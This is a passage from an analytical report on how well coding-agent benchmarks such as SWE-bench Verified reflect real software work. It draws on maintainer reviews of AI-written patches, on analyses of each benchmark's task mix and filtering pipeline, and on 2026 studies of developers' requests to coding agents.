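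An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time, give or take 19 points. METR's staff then read 15 of its patches, including four that had passed the tests, and judged that none was ready to merge. All four passing patches lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or typing problems, and one did not implement the core function correctly. The reviewers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of the four, about a third of the time the original work took.

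Four patches is a very small sample; even if half of all passing patches were ready to merge, it would contain none about one time in 16. A commenter on *METR research update algorithmic vs holistic evaluation*, a copy of the study on the forum LessWrong, also wanted another model tested, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a reputation for ignoring what users wanted. METR points out that both projects are large and mature, with stricter standards than much other software.

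METR published a larger follow-up study, *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main*, in March 2026. Four maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for 95 of the benchmark's tasks. Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, without being told which patches came from people.

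The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although the projects had already merged all of them. METR therefore divided every model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. The test scores were still 24 points higher on average than the corrected acceptance rates. About half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

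The 68% is based on only 47 human patches, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. But the true figure would have to be below 40% to close the gap, so the gap is probably real. METR favoured the agents by telling the maintainers to ignore missing tests, but put them at a disadvantage by allowing each only one attempt, when a human developer can usually revise a patch after comments. METR thinks better instructions might fix many of the problems, and does not treat the result as a limit on what agents can do.

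Tests can also be too strict, partly because developers write them to check one specific change, as OpenAI explains. METR's maintainers looked for this error in 31 failed patches across 27 issues and found it on only one issue. One might expect more, given the 82 faulty tasks in OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified. However, 27 issues are a small sample, and an agent's patch can be bad even when the test that rejected it is faulty.

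The newest model in the March study was Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR's *Notes* list no later review by maintainers up to mid-November 2026, so the size of the gap for current models is uncertain. METR has extended its other tests to more open-ended work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports that models are rapidly getting better at skills relevant to AI research, and that these skills are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

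### Can a flawed score still rank models and track progress?

Builders can answer many of these objections by saying they only want to rank systems. If maintainers would reject half of every model's passing patches, each score is too high but the order is right. METR accepts that benchmarks are useful for comparing models. The essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* makes a similar point and adds that scores may show which model is better without showing how much better. On this view, an agent that scores 60% is probably more capable than one that scores 40%, but the scores don't show that it is one and a half times as useful.

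The argument works only if the flaws affect all models about equally. In METR's March study, 60 patches from Claude Opus 4, 61 from GPT-5 and 63 from Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests. But the maintainers' reviews showed that GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models. A team that cares about readable code would have missed this difference by looking only at test scores.

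A ranking can also change with the task mix, and a builder who only wants to rank models has even more need of the statistical tests that most papers in Bean and colleagues' review lack. The reply is therefore convincing for large gaps on the kind of task tested, but weak for near-ties. Extending a ranking to other kinds of work requires evidence that it holds there.

Another defence is that a flawed measure can still track progress if everyone uses the same one. Raji and colleagues describe how shared tests helped research on speech and translation from the 1980s onward. Researchers who had reported results about twice a year could test an idea every hour and see small, steady gains. A test's flaws do little harm to such comparisons as long as the flaws stay the same over time.

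For coding agents, the gap between benchmark scores and real usefulness may change over time. Contamination can grow as tasks circulate online, and developers may tune their models to a popular benchmark. METR found that the maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, but the evidence for this is weak. Among models that were the best available at release, the difference was only 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The maintainers' scores would also rise more slowly in points if maintainers always rejected the same share of passing patches. If they rejected half, a 20-point rise in the test score would mean a 10-point rise in accepted patches, and both would have grown by the same proportion.

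Scores on SWE-bench and its successors have risen so much since 2023 that coding agents have clearly improved. It is much harder to tell from the scores whether agents improved faster in one year than in another, or how useful the improvement is in practice. In early 2025, the best models could complete 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own, yet a METR trial found that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) suggests that newer models speed developers up, although METR no longer considers that kind of trial reliable. Usefulness seems to have risen along with scores, but nobody could tell from a score of around 50% whether the tools would save time.

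None of these defences shows that a score predicts how well a model will do on a buyer's own code, which is what matters most to the buyer. Ganhotra imagines an engineering director who sees "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a sales presentation and reorganises a team around the model. The director gains little from knowing that the model ranks above its rivals, that models are improving, or that the score is valid for a certain set of Python issues. The director could expect the model to fix 70% of the team's bugs only if the benchmark's tasks resembled those bugs and its standard of success were close to that of the team's code reviewers.

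## How skewed are the task mixes of existing benchmarks, and why?

An engineering director needs to know what tasks a benchmark contains before comparing it with the team's own work. Many of the available figures on these tasks come from outsiders who counted or labelled them after release.

### SWE-bench Verified: nearly half Django, mostly under an hour

*What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, an Epoch AI analysis by Brand and Denain (2025), reports that nearly half of the benchmark's 500 tasks come from Django. The five largest repositories supply over 80% of the tasks, and the five smallest only about 8%. All the code is in Python. Half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier, so the tasks include few of the features Python programmers have adopted since.

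The reviewers' time estimates, made for an experienced engineer who knows the codebase, break down as follows:

| Estimated time | Share of tasks | Average lines changed in the gold patch |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 39% | 5 |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 52% | 14 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 8% | 50 |
| Over 4 hours | 3 tasks | not reported |

These estimates may be too low. METR had engineers fix four of the tasks in the shortest group, which took them 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Four tasks are too few to correct the other estimates, and it isn't clear how well those engineers knew the code. But larger patches have longer estimates, which suggests the reviewers at least put the tasks in roughly the right order.

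Brand and Denain also cite an analysis by Amazon, which classified 87% of the tasks as bug fixes, 9% as feature requests and 4% as refactoring. The average change touches fewer than two functions.

Some of the issues include a suggested fix, as Augustin's login ticket did. Other researchers have called this a leak that makes the benchmark unrealistically easy. Brand and Denain disagree, because many open-source projects ask people to propose a fix when they report a bug. The hints are therefore realistic for open-source projects, but a team whose bug reports come from customers will probably see few of them.

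### Newer benchmarks contain fewer bug fixes

SWE-Bench Pro has a different mix, with 54.7% new features, 39.1% bug fixes and about 6% everything else. These figures come from *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (Slinko, Golubev and Titov, 2026), by researchers at JetBrains, a company that makes programming tools. They used a language model to sort the benchmark's tasks into 16 kinds of request.

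Three smaller benchmarks from 2026 have a wider mix. The code part of *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026) deliberately limits bug fixing to 10 of its 80 tasks, and presents each task as a request from a developer, an algorithm engineer, a product manager, a tester or an operations engineer. *VibeMemBench* (2026), which tests agents' memory of earlier work, has 111 tasks from 90 repositories. *REAP* (Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues, 2026) describes Harvest, a private benchmark at Meta whose tasks are requests that Meta's developers typed to a coding assistant.

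| Benchmark | Tasks | Bug fixes | Other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 87% | Features 9%, refactoring 4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, public part | 731 | 39.1% | New features 54.7% |
| VibeMemBench | 111 | Under a third | Features, interfaces, configuration, test infrastructure |
| Harvest | 132 | Under a quarter | Refactoring and features are the largest groups |
| WorkBuddy Bench, code part | 80 | 12.5% | Features, code engineering, testing, algorithms, analytics |

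The rows are only roughly comparable, because each benchmark's labels come from a different group with its own list of categories.

Python still dominates most public benchmarks. Xu and colleagues labelled 2,480 tasks from five benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and the public part of SWE-Bench Pro, and found that 71.7% were in Python, 13.5% in Go and 8.7% in JavaScript. Only 7.5% concerned security, 3.0% user interfaces and 2.9% databases. *MemTrace* reports that SWE-EVO, a newer set of 48 tasks from seven projects, is entirely in Python. The most common language in Harvest is Hack, which Meta developed for its own use and few public benchmarks include.

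### What each filter removes

The builders of issue-derived benchmarks didn't set out to collect bug fixes. They needed tasks with a written request, a known solution and an automatic check, and small bugs tend to meet all of these requirements. An invented list of one team's work shows what happens to the rest:

| Piece of work | Why it does not become a task |
|---|---|
| Answering a colleague's question about the code | It produces no code change |
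| Planning a redesign | It produces no code change |
| Reviewing someone else's change | The review consists of comments, and the benchmark keeps only the code |
| Trying out a new search method, then dropping it | The team never merged the change |
| Repairing a crashed server at night | Nobody opened an issue |
| Correcting a deployment script | The change came without tests |
| Splitting a long module into three | The tests pass both before and after |
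| Adding an export command | The tests call a function whose name the issue doesn't mention |
| Fixing a payment error | The old version needs an outside service that no longer exists |
| Fixing a date that prints wrongly | It passes every filter and becomes a task |

Each filtering stage removes a large share of the candidate tasks. Jimenez and colleagues filtered out 88% of their pull requests because they were not merged, had no linked issue or did not change tests. They filtered out 80% of the rest based on test runs.

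These proportions vary between projects, as they did for Django and Matplotlib. About 20% of the pull requests from Pylint passed the first set of checks, but only 7% of those remained after the test runs. For Requests, a library for web connections, the figures were 4% and 52%. A project's weight in the benchmark therefore depends partly on its developers' habits and partly on how easily old versions of its code still run. The filters clearly favour small bugs, but the published counts are by repository, not by kind of work, so they don't show how many refactorings or features each filter removed, or how much of the skew each one caused.

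Human screening adds to the skew. Brand and Denain point out that the reviewers of SWE-bench Verified also removed issues with an unclear scope, some of which an engineer could have solved with more context. Such issues make unfair tests, but engineers normally have to deal with them in their work.

### Twelve repositories, chosen because someone had to install them

The need for a working environment also limits which projects builders consider. Each old version of a project needs the right language version, libraries and test commands. Vergopoulos, Müller and Vechev (2025), in *Automated Benchmark Generation for Repository-Level Coding Tasks*, argue that SWE-bench has only 12 repositories because its builders set these environments up by hand. Two of the 12 repositories supply over half of SWE-bench's tasks.

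All 12 repositories in SWE-bench are libraries, meaning code that other programs use. Vergopoulos and colleagues expect applications, which people run directly, to have different kinds of bugs because they are built differently. They also expect popular projects to have tidier code and clearer issues than most. If they are right, a SWE-bench score may be a poor measure of how well an agent works on ordinary software.

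To test this, they built SetupAgent, a system that uses a language model to find a project's installation instructions, run them and repair errors for up to four rounds. It installs only library versions that existed when the issue was written, and accepts the result if at least 95% of the project's tests pass. They used it to create the benchmarks SWEE-Bench, which has 885 tasks from 366 mostly less popular repositories, and SWA-Bench, which has 535 tasks from 44 applications.

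The new tasks need bigger changes. The average gold patch edits 170 lines in SWEE-Bench and 104 in SWA-Bench, compared with 41 in SWE-bench when counted the same way. Patches in the new benchmarks also edit about twice as many files. Some agents also scored lower on the new tasks. There was less support for the expectation about clearer issues. Issues in SWEE-Bench are shorter than those in SWE-bench (125 words against 181) but otherwise fairly similar, and those in SWA-Bench are longer.

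Automation has not removed the environment filter. For SWEE-Bench, Vergopoulos and colleagues started from the 8,000 most downloaded Python packages. Of these, 2,377 had a usable repository with at least one suitable pull request, but SetupAgent could install and test only 514 of them. The researchers also examined five failures among the applications and found that three could be tested only by starting a set of containers, which SetupAgent could not do. Software that is complicated to deploy is therefore more likely to drop out, and that includes much of the software companies run.

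### Starting from developers' requests

Meta's method doesn't need an issue, because each task starts from what a developer typed. It still grades with tests, so it has to drop any request that tests can't check. A language model sorts the requests into 17 kinds and discards several, including documentation, explanations of code and changes that affect only the user interface. Jha and colleagues also required a merged change that came from a single conversation, and for this study they kept only conversations with one request. These filters reduced tens of thousands of changes to 132 tasks.

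The model discarded some requests that were testable. Jha and colleagues checked 100 of its decisions by hand and judged 57 of the requests testable, but the model had rejected 10 of those 57. It had misclassified requests such as "Can you add some logs" as investigations instead of code changes.

Even the order of the filters affects the mix. Meta's pipeline at first ran every candidate test once and then removed tests unrelated to the code change. Jha and colleagues later removed the irrelevant tests first, which left time to run the remaining ones several times. They wanted more reliable tests and had not planned to alter the mix, but the new order produced 132 tasks instead of 108 and added tasks in Kotlin, Swift and TypeScript. It kept all the earlier fixes to types, builds and code style, but only 60% of the tasks that remove unused code.

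Benchmark builders can include work that tests don't cover if they find another way to grade it. Xu and colleagues, for example, had a language model check answers about code against a list of points. But Slinko and colleagues consider automatic checking of plans and code reviews an open problem. They recommend reporting such work as missing instead of adding tasks that nobody can grade properly.

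### The same tasks under different labels

The share of bug fixes also depends on who labels the tasks. Xu and colleagues labelled all 2,480 tasks in their survey as bug fixes, but Slinko and colleagues classified more than half of SWE-Bench Pro as new features.

Different definitions may explain much of this. For their own benchmark, Xu and colleagues counted any change that resolved an error or a failing test as a bug fix. Every task in an issue-derived benchmark has a test that fails before the change, so all of them could count as bug fixes under a strict reading of this definition. Slinko and colleagues judged from the wording of the request whether the user wanted to repair or add something. SWE-Bench Pro's rewritten issues come with lists of requirements, which may make some repairs read like new features.

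Developers' tags don't clearly show how skewed SWE-bench is toward bug fixes. Jimenez and colleagues counted 2,289 tags on its issues, of which 442 marked bugs, 39 regressions (things that used to work) and 167 features. The other 1,641 were tags such as "help wanted" and "Easy", or the name of a component. The paper describes most of the issues as bug fixes, which is probably right, but only about a fifth of the tags mark bugs or regressions. Among tags that identify a type of work, features make up 26%, well above the 9% that Amazon found in SWE-bench Verified. The two figures cover different sets of tasks, and projects may tag features more consistently than bugs.

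Language models also disagree when they use the same definitions. Slinko and colleagues had three models label the messages from 100 recorded coding sessions, and pairs of models agreed on 76.1% of the labels on average. There were no human labels to show which model was right. The researchers didn't report agreement for benchmark tasks, which are longer and more detailed than chat messages, so it may be higher or lower there. Features would lose their lead in SWE-Bench Pro if about 57 of the 731 tasks (8%) were relabeled from features to bug fixes. The lead is therefore not secure, although the labeling errors would have to be mostly in that direction to overturn it.

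People do only somewhat better. The two researchers who checked Meta's labels agreed on 85% of them before discussing their differences, even though they were judging only whether tests could check a request.

The labels are still useful. Slinko and colleagues use one model and one set of definitions to label both benchmarks and developers' requests, so at least the definitions match. If someone instead compares Amazon's figure for the share of bug fixes in a benchmark with another group's figure for real work, the difference may come from the definitions.

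### Measuring the change instead of naming it

A two-line correction and the repair of a component that half the program depends on can both count as bug fixes. Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan (2026), in *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice*, therefore measured the gold patches themselves. They had been looking for a benchmark of feature work and found that the available ones differed too much for them to know which to choose. They compared 2,487 Python tasks from five benchmarks:

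| Benchmark | Tasks | Source of the tasks | Does the agent get hints about the code to write? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | Issues and their merged fixes | No |
| SWE-Gym Lite | 230 | The same, from other repositories | No |
| FEA-Bench | 1,401 | Merged changes that add functions or classes | Yes |
| FeatBench | 156 | Merged changes that alter existing functions without adding or deleting any | No |
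| FeatureBench | 200 | Working code that the builders removed for the agent to restore | Yes, for most tasks |

A language model labelled most tasks in the first two benchmarks as fixes and most in the other three as features.

Shayanfar and colleagues describe each gold patch by its *spread*, *novelty* and *centrality*. Spread is how widely the change is distributed over the codebase, and it has two measures. The first is entropy, which shows how evenly the changed lines are divided among the files:

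entropy = −(1 / log₂ n) × Σ p_k log₂ p_k

where n is the number of changed files and p_k is the share of the changed lines in file k. Two files with half the changes each give an entropy of 1, and a 90/10 split gives 0.47. A change to a single file counts as 0. Ten equally changed files also give 1, so entropy means little without the number of files. The second measure, radius, is the share of the project's folders that contain a changed file, either directly or in a subfolder:

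radius = folders containing a changed file / all folders in the repository

Novelty is the share of changed lines that are additions:

novelty = lines added / (lines added + lines deleted)

Centrality describes the code that the change touches, using four measures. Fan-in is based on how many other modules import the changed ones:

fan-in = imports of the changed modules / imports of all modules in the repository

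Fan-out does the same for the modules that the changed ones import. Churn is the share of the project's commits (saved changes) in the previous 180 days that touched any of the same files. Mass is the changed functions' share of the project's code, weighted by size and complexity.

The Django login fix from the first section changes one file, so its entropy is 0. It adds two lines and deletes none, so its novelty is 1, the highest possible value, even though the fix is not inventive. Novelty measures only the form of an edit, so an added comment counts as much as an added feature.

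To compare the benchmarks, Shayanfar and colleagues reduced each of the three properties to one number per task. They used radius alone for spread, because many patches change a single file and so have an entropy of 0. They averaged the logarithms of the four centrality measures. They then put benchmarks in the same group unless the difference between them was both statistically significant and at least 0.2 standard deviations.

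Of the ten possible pairs of benchmarks, seven differed on all three properties and three differed on two. For each property, the procedure sorted the five benchmarks into four groups, so only one pair shared a group. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Gym Lite, which both consist mostly of fixes, differed on all three properties. SWE-Gym Lite and FeatBench, which have different labels, matched on novelty.

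Task selection explains some of the differences. FeatBench excludes changes that add functions, so its patches mix additions and deletions much as bug fixes do. FeatureBench tasks require restoring code that was removed, so nearly every line of the gold patches is an addition. FEA-Bench has the lowest centrality of the three feature benchmarks, perhaps because newly added code has little history and few other modules depend on it yet.

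Benchmarks in different groups may differ only slightly. The minimum difference is 0.2 standard deviations, and two bell curves that far apart overlap by about 92%. Some of the differences may be much larger, but being in different groups doesn't show that. Tasks from the same repository also resemble each other, and the analysis doesn't correct for this, so the differences may look more certain than they are. The study gives good reason not to assume that benchmarks with the same label are interchangeable, but it doesn't show that they test different skills.

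The researchers also ran six agents on all the tasks, three with Anthropic's Claude models and three with Alibaba's Qwen models, for 14,922 runs in total. Successful runs tended to involve changes with lower spread and centrality. The associations were weak to moderate, from 0.14 to 0.35 on a scale where 0 means none and 1 means perfect. More than half of the tasks come from FEA-Bench, so some of the pattern may reflect differences between the benchmarks rather than an effect of spread or centrality.

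A gold patch is also only one possible solution. Among the 1,083 tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 resolved, its patches were typically larger than the gold patch on FeatBench and smaller on FeatureBench. Comments and documentation make up a third of the gold-patch lines in FeatureBench, and an agent can often pass the tests without restoring them. A profile based on gold patches therefore describes what the original developers did, which may be more or less than the task requires.

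### Coding tasks and the rest of the labour market

Agent benchmarks as a whole also favour some kinds of work over others. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compares 43 benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with the jobs Americans do. It uses a language model to match tasks to the occupations and work activities in the O\*NET database, then compares the number of tasks in each field with the number of people employed there and their total pay.

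The tasks are heavily concentrated in computer and mathematical occupations, which account for 7.6% of US employment. Other fields get little attention even though much of their work happens on a computer:

| Field | Share of its work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal work | 70% | 0.3% |

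The work activities are skewed too. Many benchmark tasks involve "getting information" and "working with computers", but these activities make up 3.1% and 2.4% of employment when Wang and colleagues weight each job by the activity's importance to it. Few tasks involve dealing with other people, although most jobs do. Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to "methodological convenience", since researchers prefer tasks that are easy to state and check. Researchers leave planning and code review out of coding benchmarks for the same reason.

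The mapping seems reasonably reliable, since the model agreed with two human reviewers about 90% of the time on a sample of 90 tasks. Three large benchmarks supply two thirds of the 72,342 tasks, and to save money the researchers analysed a sample of 10,288, with no more than a few hundred from most benchmarks. The percentages therefore depend partly on which benchmarks they collected and how many tasks they took from each. A different selection would change the exact figures, but probably not the finding that management and legal work are scarce.

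This skew matters for claims about agents in the economy, but it is not a fault in a coding benchmark, which is meant to represent software development rather than the whole US labour market. SWE-bench covers only three of the 23 job families in O\*NET, and a team choosing a coding agent has no reason to want tasks from the other 20. Adding tasks about contracts and budgets would make SWE-bench more representative of the labour market but a worse measure of how well agents program.

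A good match with the labour market would also reveal little about the mix of tasks within software work, because employment figures are headcounts. A developer who spends the year fixing bugs counts the same as one who spends it designing systems. In a comparison by occupation, a benchmark made entirely of bug fixes would be classed as computer work, and so would one made entirely of new features.

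## What do developers ask coding agents to do?

Logs of requests to coding agents show the mix of tasks within software work, which employment figures leave out. Several companies and research groups published studies of such logs in 2026, though the logs cover only work that people hand to an agent.

### Everyday requests in JetBrains' editors

Slinko and colleagues analysed 4,782 sessions from everyday work in JetBrains' programming editors. Each session is one conversation between a developer and the agent, and together they contain about 14,000 user messages, which the researchers report only as anonymous totals. A language model read each message without the rest of the conversation and gave it one of the 16 labels that the researchers also used for SWE-Bench Pro. If a message contained several requests, the model labelled the main one.

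Bug fixes made up 25.9% of the messages and new features 18.9%. Together they made up less than half, but the same classifier put 93.8% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks in these two groups. In the other messages, developers asked the agent to explain code, answer questions, plan, review, refactor or run something.

The balance between bug fixes and features also differs. Bug fixes are 58% of the two combined in the JetBrains sessions but 42% in SWE-Bench Pro. To bring that benchmark closer to these users' requests, a builder would have to add other kinds of work and raise the ratio of bug fixes to features.

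About half of the sessions (50.9%) contain a single message, and 33% contain three or more. In these longer sessions, developers often switch between types of request. Someone who starts by requesting a feature may then ask how the existing code behaves, and later ask for a plan and a review. General programming questions make up 9.7% of the messages in longer sessions, and questions about the project's own code make up another 6.1%. First messages average 30.7 words and later ones 16 to 19, so developers seem to add details as they go.

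The percentages depend on how the categories are defined and on which model assigns the labels, since different models agree only about three quarters of the time. For example, a pasted error message with no instructions counts as a bug fix, but a request to diagnose a failure without fixing it counts as "debug". Another researcher might reasonably put both in one group.

### Sessions that developers put online

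*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected coding-agent sessions stored in public code repositories by developers who had installed a logging tool from Entire.io and chosen to publish their logs. The first release, in April, had about 6,000 sessions, according to *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026). By September it had almost 18,000 sessions from 707 repositories, with more than 229,000 user prompts. About 69% of the sessions used Anthropic's Claude Code.

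The most common specific request in SWE-chat is for help understanding existing code, at 18.2% of prompts. Operations in the version-control system git, such as saving and sharing changes, account for 12.6%, and creating code and debugging for 12.1% each. Another 31.5% are labelled "other", partly because the classifier saw each prompt without its context, which it would need to classify a reply like "yes, the second one". If the unclassified prompts divide like the rest, debugging would rise to about 18% and understanding code to about 27%.

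In a quarter of the sessions, the developer wrote all the code that was saved to the project and used the agent for other help, such as explanations or git commands. A benchmark that grades only code changes cannot score this help.

*Programming by Chat* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 11,579 sessions with Cursor and GitHub Copilot, two AI assistants that developers use inside a code editor. The sessions contain 74,998 messages from 899 developers who saved their chats with a tool called SpecStory and committed the files to public repositories. Researchers hadn't asked them to, so the developers weren't performing for a study. But people who publish their chats may work differently from those who don't.

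Tang and colleagues allowed several labels per message, and about 30% of messages received more than one. Their classifier's input also included the previous exchange. When tested on 400 messages that two researchers had labelled by hand, the classifier scored 0.80 on a measure that combines missed and mistaken labels, where 1 is perfect.

Requests to write or change code were the largest category, at 34.5% of messages. Only 5.9% of messages asked for something new, while 24.8% asked the agent to adjust existing or unfinished code. Reports of failures made up 24.0%, and requests for information or advice made up 19.2%.

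Some of these failures came from the agent's own work. In the longer sessions that centred on debugging, the developer typically began by asking for a change, which then caused unexpected behaviour. A "fix this" request in a usage log can therefore refer to code the agent wrote minutes earlier, whereas an issue-derived task may involve a fault that went unnoticed in a mature library for years.

### Logs from the agents' providers

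AI companies can study people who would never publish their conversations. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each transcript and assigned the session to one of nine kinds of work:

| Kind of work | Share of sessions |
|---|---|
| Fixing something broken | 26% |
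| Building something new | 25% |
| Operating software, such as deploying or monitoring it | 17% |
| Planning a change or exploring a system | 14% |
| Analysing data or writing prose | 13% |
| Testing code or directing other agents | 5% |

The table combines some of the nine. Anthropic checked the labels against automatic records of code edits, and more than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code contained such edits. The study leaves out non-interactive use, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity.

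*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's study of its own agent, Codex, also found a broad mix of uses. The most common include writing code, understanding it, checking it, managing applications and "engineering operations". Users in outside organisations concentrate more on coding, while OpenAI's staff use Codex more for research and business tasks.

Shi and colleagues drew their recorded requests from 20,000 sessions in June and July 2026, with about the same number from each day. Bug fixing accounted for 13.8% of the 7,590 coding sessions with a task-type label, compared with 67.4% of the SWE-bench-style tasks they labelled the same way.

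Another 7,013 coding sessions had no task-type label, so the 13.8% share for bug fixing is uncertain. Even if all of them were for bug fixing, the share would be about 55%, still below the benchmarks' 67.4%.

### Why the shares differ

The studies' figures for three broad kinds of request vary widely:

| Source | What is counted | Fixing | Building something new | Questions, explanation or planning |
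|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slinko and colleagues | Messages, one label each | 25.9% | 18.9% | 15.8% (longer sessions only, without planning) |
| Baumann and colleagues | Prompts, one label each | 12.1% | 12.1% | 18.2% (understanding code only) |
| Tang and colleagues | Messages, several labels allowed | 24.0% | 5.9% | 19.2% |
| Shi and colleagues | Coding sessions with a task-type label | 13.8% | – | – |
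| Anthropic | Sessions, one label each | 26% | 25% | 14% |

Much of the gap between 5.9% and 25% for new work probably comes from counting different units. If a developer asks for an export button and then sends six corrections, Anthropic would probably count one session of building, while Tang and colleagues would count one request for something new and six for changes. In Tang and colleagues' data, new work makes up 15.9% of opening messages and 4.0% of later ones.

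Some records use an even smaller unit. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) explains that Claude Code splits a coding job into smaller calls to the model, which the company's analysis labels as separate tasks. One developer request can therefore appear as several tasks of different kinds.

Researchers must also decide whether heavy users count more than light ones. In Johnston and colleagues' comparison of Codex with ChatGPT, the average engineer in outside organisations got 26.8% of their AI-generated text from Codex, but Codex produced 88.3% of the text generated for all the engineers together. The figures differ because a few engineers used Codex very heavily and most barely used it. Weighting affects a task mix too, because the few people who run agents all day may ask for different things from everyone else.

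Requests differ between products and users even when they are classified with the same labels. Slinko and colleagues ran their classifier on 1,000 sessions from each of three public collections. The SpecStory chats were closest to the JetBrains sessions but involved more planning. Requests to run commands dominated DataClaw, a set of sessions shared by volunteers, while running commands and planning were the most prominent requests in SWE-chat. In these samples, 52% to 70% of sessions had at least three messages, compared with 33% at JetBrains.

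Developers' requests can depend on the product they use, because they choose it for a purpose and learn what it does well. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) reports that people get more explanations from its chat product than from Claude Code. A developer may ask a chatbot how a library works and then have an agent write the code, so a log from either product would show only part of the work.

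A team would therefore do better to start from the study whose product and users are most like its own than to treat an average of the five studies as the true task mix.

### Can usage logs serve as a standard?

A benchmark designer could treat one of these logs as the target population and choose tasks to match it. Shi and colleagues built their benchmark this way, and Slinko and colleagues reshape existing tasks to match the JetBrains sessions. A log is evidence of demand, but it also reflects what current agents can do, who agreed to be recorded and how the researchers counted.

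**Developers ask for what they expect to work.** If an agent keeps failing at database migrations, developers will probably stop asking for them, even if they still need them. Migrations would then disappear from the usage log, and a benchmark matched to that log would give no credit to a later agent that could do them.

People seem to give agents larger tasks as the agents improve. Johnston and colleagues used a model to estimate how long an experienced person would need for the tasks people gave Codex. The share of sampled individual users who sent at least one request estimated at eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% by May 2026.

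Better agents may not be the only cause of this large rise. The number of Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, so the two months cover different groups of people. Users who send more requests are also more likely to have sent at least one long one, even if the typical request hasn't changed.

Counting messages can also make the tasks an agent does badly look more common than they are. A bug that the agent fixes at once takes one message, while one that it keeps getting wrong may take ten. Counting sessions instead reduces this problem but hides the other requests made in the same session.

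**Volunteers are not typical.** About 16% of the sessions in SWE-chat come from Entire.io's own repository. In Tang and colleagues' data, 67.3% of the repositories have a single contributor, and the median project has 15 commits. Large companies with old private code, strict review and many contributors are mostly missing from both datasets.

SWE-chat can also miss failures, because a session log never reaches the public repository if the developer discards everything the agent did. SWE-chat may therefore underrepresent work that agents often fail at completely. Providers' logs should include the discarded sessions, but each provider has logs only from its own customers.

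**A count of requests doesn't measure time or value.** In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues recorded 4,265 Claude Code and Codex sessions by 43 users at the University of Washington, including themselves. They removed the message text before release, so the data can't show what people asked for. The agents' effort was spread unevenly across sessions, which cost $9.70 on average at list prices but had a median cost of $0.61.

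The cheaper half of the sessions therefore made up no more than about 3% of the total cost. The most expensive 1% cost at least $178 each and together made up at least 18% of the total. A task mix based on session counts would give the cheaper half 50% of the weight.

Cost is a poor measure of value, since an agent can spend a lot of money without making progress. But if expensive sessions tend to involve different kinds of work from cheap ones, a benchmark weighted by cost would have a different task mix from one weighted by number of sessions. To find out whether they do, researchers would need task labels and costs for the same sessions.

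Counting all requests equally also gives little weight to rare but important ones. Very few messages may ask an agent to delete data or check a change for security flaws, so a small benchmark matched to the log might contain neither. Slinko and colleagues recommend testing such requests separately and reporting their scores apart from the main result.

**The mix of tasks changes quickly.** In Anthropic's data, fixing broken code fell from 33% of sessions to 19% in seven months. Operating software rose from 14% to 21%, and writing and data analysis together rose from about 10% to 20%. The estimated freelance-market price of the average session's work rose by 27%.

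A benchmark that matched the October mix would have been badly out of date by April. The change in fixing alone would require moving at least 14 in every 100 tasks to another category. Slinko and colleagues therefore advise builders to publish the date of the usage data with the benchmark.

Anthropic's figures don't show why fixing declined. Agents may have made fewer mistakes that needed repair, or new customers may have wanted other things. If the first explanation is right, part of the earlier demand for bug fixing came from agents' own mistakes, and a benchmark that copied the October mix would overstate how much bug fixing developers ask for as agents improve.

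### Better than a designer's guess?

Supporters of usage logs can reply that every benchmark has a task mix, even if nobody measured demand first. A designer who ignores the logs still has to choose the share of each type of task, or accept whatever shares result from filtering. The logs at least come from people who wanted something done, and other researchers can question how those people were selected.

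The evidence is strongest where the studies agree, because they cover different products and count different things. Fixing accounts for 12% to 26% of requests in these studies, far below the 87% that Amazon reports for SWE-bench Verified. Different definitions could explain some of that gap, but are unlikely to explain all of it, because Shi and colleagues found a large gap even when they used the same labels for benchmarks and requests. The studies also agree that people often ask agents to explain code, plan or run things, which most benchmarks built from issues don't test.

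The logs are much less useful for setting exact shares. A designer deciding whether bug fixes should make up 15% or 25% of a benchmark can find logs that support either figure. Choosing a log is therefore also a matter of judgement, but readers can check the choice if the designer names the product, the users, the unit and the dates.

A benchmark designer may also have good reason to depart from usage logs. A benchmark that tests whether agents can do work that developers don't yet trust them with needs tasks that few people request. Usage logs suit narrower questions, such as how often an agent will satisfy the next request from a similar group of users. They can't show what share of a developer's whole job an agent could do, because they omit the work developers don't give to agents.

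## Does the task mix change scores and rankings?

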